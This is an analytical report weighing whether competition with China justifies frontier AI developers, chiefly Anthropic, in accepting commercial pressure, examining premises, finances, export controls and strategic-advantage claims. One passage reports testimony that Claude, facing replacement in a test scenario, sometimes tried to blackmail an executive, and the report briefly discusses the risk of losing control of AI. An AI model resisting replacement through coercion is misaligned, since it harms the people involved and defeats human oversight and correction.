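# Does competition with authoritarian states justify frontier AI developers in accepting commercial pressure?

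## Frontier AI developers, commercial pressure and the rivalry with China

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the character and values that the American company Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text in training and released it in January 2026 with a short announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In a passage near the end on Claude's possible wellbeing, Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure". They describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain. They say the company is pursuing this strategy in a "nonideal environment" of competition, too little time and money, and immature science, but that it still takes full responsibility for its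 actions.

Earlier in the document, Askell and Carlsmith explain the bet by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. They call commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company a say in policy and industry norms. Neither passage mentions China, and the rival in both is a careless developer of any nationality. Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats a government as the rival and says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian regimes such as the Chinese Communist Party.

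The two lines of thought combine into the competition argument, which holds that rivalry with authoritarian states justifies a frontier developer in accepting commercial pressure. Its six premises concern the stakes, the rival, the company's own contribution, its need for money, the safety of pursuing a lead and the downsides of each compromise. Anthropic states the argument most fully, but other Western developers reason in similar ways. Critics answer that such reasoning can excuse almost anything.

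### The developers and their costs

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Five American companies have the most resources to do this: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

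China has more competing AI developers than the United States, but none is as dominant as the American leaders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. The order of the top developers depends on the measure used. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report on a weekly ranking by blind user votes, listed Google in the first three places in late November, Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh. Moonshot was the highest-ranked Chinese developer, at twenty-second. Such votes measure users' preferences, which are not quite the same as a model's capabilities.

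Most of the money goes to training and serving models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for customers. Both need specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Serving is getting cheaper per task, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than unit costs are falling, so the total bill keeps rising.

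The sums are large even by the standards of heavy industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI breaks the company's $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025 into $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for serving customers and $2.9 billion for staff. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.5 billion.

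Being first adds to the cost. Epoch AI compared OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax and found that the final training run of a model takes only a small share of a developer's research computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments to find which ideas work at scale. A company that is behind can learn this from the leaders and skip many of the experiments, so a leader partly finances its followers' progress.

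### Terms of the contest

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Because chips are physical goods that only a few firms can make, they are easier to withhold than ideas or people.

Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries, exploit that fact. The United States has tightened its controls against China over several years. Because the supply chain also runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the controls work best when allies join in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that democracies share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. This policy would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

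A developer short of compute can save some through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training data. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to Chinese developers doing it to American models on a large scale without permission, and calls this an attack.

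The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) gives it 46 points on a standard index of capability, against 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading closed model in early November. Open-weight models give users a cheap system that no supplier can switch off, but, as Anthropic stresses, anyone can also remove the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed, though Moonshot's release suggests this shift is far from complete.

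The lead is the time a follower would need to match the leader's current models. Analysts usually estimate it from how long ago the leader's models performed as well as the follower's do now. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on tests of hacking ability, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That figure equals the lead only if the follower now advances as fast as the leader did then. The follower may be slower if it has less compute, or faster if it uses distillation. Anthropic thinks the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

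Developers write and revise their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what safeguards they then require. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023, and Anthropic describes it as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Three versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Amodei defends this flexibility by arguing that a company following a rigid list can put most of its compliance effort into requirements that turn out to matter little, while missing the largest risks. The same flexibility allows a company to loosen a rule that has become expensive to follow.

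Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes Amodei comparing it to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but chooses to go 90.

### Five kinds of commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is the influence that investors, customers and competitors have on what developers build, when they release it and whom they serve. It takes at least five forms.

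Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record offering. Huamani reports that the company now faces pressure from shareholders to extract profit from a technology its own leaders describe as an existential threat. Its legal structure gives it some protection. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator. A trust with no financial stake generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders have little chance of outvoting the management. But they can still sell their shares, and a falling share price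 makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff whose pay includes stock.

Frontier AI developers would need revenue even without shareholders, because they have to pay for chips and data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentator's close reading of the filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is in no danger of running out of cash soon, since Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year, but it has to keep growing to meet commitments of this size.

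Competitors influence when developers release models. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to several of its models proving unpopular while OpenAI's Astra impressed users. Customers can switch quickly, so a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose sales within weeks. A stock market listing adds pressure from investors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot and analysts conclude that Anthropic is slow and "too safe", even though the delay was right. Anthropic warns that if Chinese developers draw close, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner, without prudent checks. In user rankings, however, each American developer's closest competitors are other American developers, whose launches are likely to affect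 week-to-week release decisions more than Chinese launches do.

Large customers also make demands on AI developers, and some of the largest are armed forces. SAN reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in late February 2026. The dispute was still unresolved in early June, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed it among the issues prospective shareholders should follow. A defence ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can do more than buy from someone else, because it is part of a government that has other ways to put pressure on the supplier.

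Companies also apply pressure themselves, by lobbying governments for favourable rules. The motive is still commercial, and it can affect which policies a company presents as necessary for safety or security. Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals, one of which would oblige developers of the largest models to submit to outside testing and let the government block dangerous releases. That proposal would burden Anthropic too. In *2028* the company asks for tighter export controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, all of which would help its sales or hinder its rivals. This overlap makes Anthropic's support weak evidence that the policies are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

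### Feeling pressure, giving way to it and seeking it out

A company feels commercial pressure when an investor, customer or competitor gives it a reason to act differently. It gives way when it acts on that reason, for example by shortening a round of safety tests because a rival has just launched. It seeks pressure out when it enters an arrangement that it knows will increase the pressure later, such as a stock-market listing or a long contract for chips.

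The distinction affects how much the "nonideal environment" can excuse. Competition and scarce resources existed before any one company made its choices, and nobody can reasonably blame a developer for feeling them. But a company chooses to list its shares, so once Anthropic's trade on the Nasdaq, its shareholders' expectations are a part of its environment that it helped to create. Its defenders can reply that no company stays at the frontier without capital on this scale. That may be true, but it has to be shown. A company can also resist commercial pressure at each stage. It can hold to its tests despite the pressure, or write limits on investors' power into its charter while seeking their money, as Anthropic did.

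### Authoritarian states, China and the Gulf

In this report, an authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot be voted out in a free election or effectively restrained by the courts, press and legislature. Many governments fit that description, but the debate is nearly always about China because, as Anthropic argues, it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled developers trying to build frontier AI. The company says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

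In these arguments, "China" refers to both a government and many companies. Anthropic treats the companies as under the Chinese Communist Party's jurisdiction and control, and the legal point is hard to dispute. But they are also businesses under commercial pressure. MiniMax and Zhipu went public in January 2026, and according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

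Not every authoritarian state is a rival in frontier AI. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are authoritarian by any ordinary definition, because no electorate can dismiss their hereditary rulers, but none of them has a developer at the frontier. They invest in the industry, buy its products and host data centres, and Washington treats them as partners. Amodei proposes a coalition that starts with democracies and later admits countries that are "less naturally aligned", provided they meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He names no Gulf state, and it is doubtful whether any of them could meet that standard.

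If authoritarian power itself is the danger, a Western developer that takes Gulf money or builds data centres in the Gulf is strengthening the kind of government it warns against. It can avoid this charge by arguing that only China has the means to dominate AI, but its case then depends more on countering a particular strategic rival than on defending democracy.

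## The argument set out premise by premise

No developer has published the competition argument in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and American officials have each published parts of it since 2024. Together the parts make this argument:

1. Stakes: the world would be much worse if an authoritarian state led in advanced AI.
2. Rivalry: such a state is trying to lead, is close, and will go on if democracies stop.
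3. Contribution: this particular company's place at the frontier makes authoritarian dominance less likely.
4. Need: the company cannot keep that place without accepting commercial pressure.
5. Net safety: pursuing the lead does not create more risk than it removes.
6. Proportion: the particular compromise costs less than it gains.

Conclusion: the company is justified in making that compromise.

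In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject a similar argument about countries, that a nation should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They find four assumptions behind the argument: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains enough power to dominate the world, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is, and that some other actor is racing or is likely to. The first three assumptions support a version of the Stakes premise, and the last is close to the Rivalry premise.

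Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum usually treat the American government as the racer. The competition argument needs more premises when a company makes it, because a company, unlike the government, has to show that it matters to America's position. They also point out that a nation might race purely in its own interest, but that the view that it morally ought to race requires its victory to be much better for the world. A company that asks the public to tolerate its compromises is making the moral claim.

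### How the premises fit together

The premises combine by multiplication. Suppose a compromise raises the chance that the company stays at the frontier by *p*, and that its staying there lowers the chance of an authoritarian lead by *q*. Let *S* be the harm an authoritarian lead would do. The company's work may also speed up the whole field, so let *r* be the resulting rise in the chance of an AI disaster and *D* the harm of that disaster. If the compromise itself does harm *K*, it is worth making only when

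*p* × (*q* × *S* − *r* × *D*) > *K*

The Stakes premise is that *S* is large. The Rivalry premise is that there is a real chance of an authoritarian lead, so the company has a risk to reduce. The Contribution premise is that *q* is above zero. The Need premise implies that *p* is large for commercial pressure as a whole, though *p* may be tiny for a single contract or launch date. The Net safety premise is that the bracket is positive, and the Proportion premise is that the whole inequality holds.

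As a hypothetical example, if cutting a round of tests raised the company's chance of staying at the frontier by ten percentage points, and its presence there lowered the chance of an authoritarian lead by two percentage points, the cut would lower the chance of an authoritarian lead by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. A company that defends the cut by describing life under a world-dominating dictatorship has not said how large either effect is.

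The inequality covers only outcomes, so someone who thinks a company must keep certain promises whatever the consequences can accept all six premises and still reject the conclusion.

### What fails without each premise

Without the Stakes premise, a Chinese developer could use the argument equally well. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist skill within a year, but writes that if he slowed the work down, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He therefore feels he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He also wants open and cheap access to the best AI, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. His reasoning has the same form as the Western argument, with an American company as the feared winner. The two arguments rest on different judgements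 about whose lead would be worse, so the existence of a rival is not enough to justify either.

That judgement also depends on what "lead" means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists a dozen things a country can lead in, including cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing and consumer adoption, and notes that different countries may lead in each. He argues that the important lead is a capability gap that changes what one side can do to the other.

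Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model of the case for racing illustrates the Rivalry premise. It is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If both countries hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, getting 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Only the ranking of the scores matters.

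In the game, the rival's choice does not depend on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can influence whether its opponent races, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. If China would slow down when America did, restraint could lead to the outcome where both score 3. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the rival "will go on if democracies stop". The claim that China is trying to lead is also open to dispute. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI.

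The Stakes and Rivalry premises are about countries, so they cannot show that any one company matters. If Anthropic left the frontier tomorrow, four American developers would remain. Oly's *Careless talk on US China AI competition* criticizes writers on AI for attributing more coherence and agency to "US" and "China" than they have. A sentence such as "America must stay ahead" does not specify which Americans, and the Contribution premise is needed to do so.

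The Need premise is that grants, public money or slower growth could not keep a company at the frontier. If they could, the company would have no reason to give in to pressure from its investors, however important the company was.

The Net safety premise deals with the possibility that the race itself is the greater danger. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* replies to a widely read essay that urged America to win the race. In the reader discussion under it, one commenter takes a 95% chance of doom as an example. The commenter reasons that if AI leads to doom, it hardly matters who built it, so the winner's nationality counts only in the remaining 5% of cases. On those figures, a race that added one percentage point of risk would eliminate a fifth of the futures in which winning matters. Few people put the danger so high, but the calculation shows that a larger risk of disaster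 makes winning less valuable as well as less safe.

Even with five premises in place, a company would have a reason to accept some commercial pressure but no way to tell which. The Proportion premise lets the argument count against a sale as well as for one. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that in September 2025 the company became the only frontier developer to refuse customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China. Their money would have helped Anthropic stay at the frontier, but serving them would also have helped the rival.

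### From country to company to compromise

People who use the argument often treat three conclusions as one: that democracies should lead in AI, that a particular company should be at the frontier, and that it should accept a particular commercial pressure.

The claim that democracies should lead is widely shared in Washington, but it leaves most policy questions open. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that American political and business leaders at a September 2025 conference agreed that the country must win but disagreed about almost everything else, including whether to sell advanced chips to China and how strictly to regulate AI at home. A White House adviser said the country still needed a "metric for winning".

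Democracies could also lead without any particular company. Other developers could supply the models, or a government could build them. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress set up a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Export controls would slow the rival even if Anthropic did not exist. A developer that uses competition between countries to justify accepting commercial pressure therefore has to show what would be lost if its own models fell behind.

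A change of vocabulary can make that step look unnecessary. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports an observation by Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher, that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Liu was criticising Amodei, but the observation applies to any developer that presents its own growth as a national interest.

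The step from being at the frontier to accepting a particular pressure is just as large. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. Even a reader who wants America to win with OpenAI's help needs to know how much the rules would slow the company, and whether that delay matters more than the interests of the people whose work it uses.

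The company's own interest also grows with each step of the argument. Many people gain if democracies lead, but the gain from a lighter rule or a bigger contract goes first to the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's worries may be genuine, but points out that his company was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares while he proposed terms for the whole industry. This is a reason to ask for more evidence for a company's claims about its own compromises than for its claims about China, though it doesn't refute Amodei's proposals.

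### Authoritarian rivals and careless rivals

The competition argument closely resembles the bet in Claude's constitution, and the two often appear together. But the bet concerns careless developers rather than any state, and the two arguments also differ over how to respond to the rival.

If an American rival such as xAI or OpenAI cut corners on testing, the constitution's argument would apply to it in full, but under the competition argument its progress would still be part of the democratic lead. A Chinese developer with excellent safety practices would not be a threat under the constitution's argument, but it would be under the competition argument, because its government could still use its models for repression or war.

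The careless-rival argument makes it easier to explain why one particular company matters, because a developer that is more careful than its competitors contributes something they do not, whereas any strong American developer adds to America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how he thinks a careful company improves the others, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that the effect is stronger for the leading company, though a company that isn't leading still has some effect, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

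This mechanism works only on competitors that lose staff and customers to Anthropic and care about losing them. It may work on OpenAI and Google, but it is much less likely to work on a Chinese developer that recruits from a different pool, and it would not obviously influence the Chinese government. Evidence that Anthropic has improved American industry practice therefore supports the constitution's bet more than it supports the competition argument.

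The two arguments can also support opposite policies. A law that slowed every American developer equally would be a good way to deal with careless American rivals, because none of them could gain by ignoring it, but it would also shorten the lead over China. A company that relies on both arguments has to say which takes priority when they conflict. Otherwise, it can pick whichever suits it.

Anthropic often describes Chinese developers as both careless and subject to an authoritarian government. Anthropic's *2028* reports that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*,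 objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. He also thinks "carefully preventing" is plainly untrue, since OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. If Chinese safety practice caught up with American practice, only the objection to the government would remain.

### Who has argued for what

Concern about careless or malicious developers preceded concern about China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy thinking in 2021 and 2022 as focused first on anyone misusing advanced AI, and then increasingly on China as the authoritarian state that might misuse it or reach AGI first. The United States imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. Amodei's account of Anthropic's founding fits this order, since he describes its aim as reducing the risk from the whole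 industry.

In 2024, the heads of two frontier developers wrote publicly about the rivalry with China. In July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in *The Washington Post* that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI. In October, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* presented an early version of his proposed coalition of democracies, which would build AI quickly and share the benefits with countries that joined. Both men wrote about what countries should do, and neither explained why his own company had to be at the frontier.

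In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, forecast AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027 and urged the incoming Trump administration to support strong export controls. DeepSeek then released R1, a cheap and capable model, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that he wrote about export controls again because these commentators misunderstood the field, where costs had been falling all along.

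In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that June that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" because America also had to get safety right. He argued for the Stakes premise by claiming that AI built in authoritarian nations will carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its builders want. As evidence, he reported that when Anthropic tested R1 as a content moderator, it rated posts more harshly if they criticised governments' human rights violations, including violations in India and the United States.

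Clark's support for the Net safety premise was weaker. He described an experiment in which Claude, facing replacement at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive, and said models from every major developer behaved similarly. He concluded that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. But evidence that American models had the problem doesn't show that American companies could manage it.

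The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan a month later, with "Winning the Race" in the title. The plan called an American and allied victory "imperative" and assumed there was a race to win. By May 2026, government officials routinely spoke of a lead. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China and saying that Beijing wanted to talk about safeguards because of the American lead.

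*2028*, which Anthropic published on the same day, contains the company's fullest case for the Stakes and Rivalry premises, and a case for Net safety based on the dangers of a close race. It also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage. This makes the argument harder to limit, because a company can't say it will stop accepting commercial pressure when the race ends. The paper comes nearest to the Need premise where it counts revenue and financing among America's strengths and says that Chinese developers lack the money to compete, but that point concerns American developers as a group.

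In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and argued that developers must slow down, but by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes allows. If China led, he wrote, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop, but finds the claim about military domination "more asserted than demonstrated" because Amodei leaves out the factories, minerals and logistics needed to turn a better model into a fleet of drones. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony".

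In his November essay, Amodei states the Stakes premise in one clause, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives more space to Anthropic's own contribution. He also says that Anthropic would give up the strategy and stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The exit condition is useful only to the extent that Anthropic is willing to test whether AI can be built safely.

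The table marks a premise as "argued" if the author gives reasons for it, "assumed" if the author relies on it without giving reasons, and "missing" if the author doesn't use it.

| Statement | Stakes | Rivalry | Contribution | Need | Net safety | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | argued | argued | missing | missing | assumed | missing |
| Amodei, October 2024 | argued | assumed | missing | missing | assumed | missing |
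| Clark, June 2025 | argued | partly argued | missing | missing | partly argued | missing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | assumed | assumed | missing | missing | assumed | missing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | argued | argued | missing | missing | argued | missing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | partly argued | assumed | argued for careless rivals | assumed | partly argued | assumed |
| Amodei, November 2026 | assumed | assumed | argued for careless rivals | assumed | assumed | assumed |

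The clearest support for the Need premise is in Claude's constitution, where Askell and Carlsmith explain what commercial success pays for, but that passage is about careless developers. Amodei's November essay makes the premise harder to apply, because he writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic is still at the frontier despite those sacrifices, so if it says that it cannot make another, it has to explain what has changed.

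## How much worse an authoritarian lead would be

A company that relies on the Stakes premise has to show that the world would be much worse with China ahead in AI than with the United States ahead, or with nobody far ahead. Most versions of the argument describe only the world with China ahead. Anthropic's *2028* describes three ways a Chinese lead could cause harm: cheaper repression, military advantage, and influence over the rules and systems that other countries adopt.

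### Repression without enforcers

Dictators need many police officers, censors and soldiers to watch citizens, read what they write, arrest them and sometimes shoot them. These people cost money, miss things and occasionally refuse orders. Anthropic argues that this dependence has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. A model could read every message in a country, and a government with armed drones would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd.

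That is a forecast, but Anthropic cites present-day evidence from Xinjiang, a region in western China. It says that state security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, and that Chinese exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Facial recognition is an older and much narrower technology than a frontier model, and the authorities in Xinjiang still employ large numbers of police. The case is good evidence that the Chinese government will use AI for repression when it can, but it doesn't show that AI can replace human enforcers.

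It is also unclear how much this harm depends on who leads. A government does not need the world's best model to spy on its own citizens. If Chinese developers stay some months behind, their government will still get each new ability some months after Washington does. Anthropic partly concedes this when it warns that China could gain an advantage with near-frontier AI by building it into its economy and security apparatus faster than democracies do. Repression inside China is therefore a better argument for export controls than for being first, since monitoring more than a billion people takes a lot of chips. A Chinese lead would add most to the harm if it extended this kind of rule beyond China, which would have to happen through military power or the systems other countries adopt.

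### Military advantage

Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu deny American allegations of military ties. The index also reports that AI-enabled targeting was prominent in the American campaign against Iran. Both sides already use AI for military purposes, but the claim that a better model would quickly change what one side could do to the other is a forecast.

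Anthropic says that a government could deploy a new capability in "weeks, not years". This is most plausible for hacking, where the weapon is itself software. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

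Tests of a later Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, suggest how large such a gap can be. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models, ran them in July. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

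If those scores were reversed, American companies and agencies would have good reason to worry. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about well-guarded systems. A model that finds flaws also helps people fix them. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The side that gets such a model first has a few months to attack, but the other side can use those months to repair its systems if it has any warning. Physical weapons take longer because someone has to manufacture them.

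### Rules and systems abroad

The third route is the hardest to define. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use everywhere. This could happen through international standards, or because people in other countries come to depend on Chinese products.

Dependence on Chinese products is already growing. In September 2025, the American standards agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which reports that downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The evaluation found that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, but it also found DeepSeek behind the best American models on almost every measure of performance. Chinese models are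 spreading without a lead in capability, so an American lead will not necessarily stop them. Anthropic treats global distribution as a separate front of the competition.

Chinese political control also may not extend to how Chinese models behave abroad. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. That is more consistent with a developer satisfying its own government than with one exporting its government's views. The finding weakens Clark's claim that AI from authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism with it, although his own test of DeepSeek's R1 as a content moderator supports the claim. Two models are too few to settle the question, and the Chinese government could later make developers censor more abroad.

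Other countries may also have reason to fear depending on the United States. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under an export-control directive, within days of the model's public release. A foreign government that had built a public service on Fable 5 would have learned that Washington could take the model away. An open-weight Chinese model carries less of this particular risk.

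### What a lead must amount to before it brings dominance

Each of these harms could be serious without being permanent. The most alarming versions of the Stakes premise rely on the stronger idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an advantage large enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader must be able to sustain its position indefinitely.

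The argument that a better model could lead to world domination has several steps. First, a country builds AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research. Many copies of this AI then speed up science and the economy, leading to new weapons among other results. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists as one possibility cyber attacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Finally, the country uses its lead to stop others from catching up. Without this step, even a large lead could be temporary, and other countries would have a chance to recover.

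Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay urged America to win the AI race, argued that a lead of "mere months" could be enough. He thought AI might soon improve itself very quickly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, so that a few months could separate AI that roughly matches humans from AI that far surpasses them. He also thought the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons.

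Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to a leader in AI dominating its rivals. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it is willing to accept, and a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence reliable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and his co-authors think nobody can say with confidence, and they borrow a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

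A second objection is that a small lead may not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A small lead would be decisive only if, at some point, one level gave complete superiority over the level just below it. A country might instead need to reach, say, level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. Such a gap would be hard to open. They note that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of computer security, while stopping a determined government from stealing a model would take the fourth or fifth. A country that feared subjugation could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

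An intelligence explosion might produce a gap that large, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, and then no country would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the score for racing alone in their model from 4 to 3, the same as each side gets if both hold back. They had already lowered the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival is racing, since it scores 1 instead of 0.

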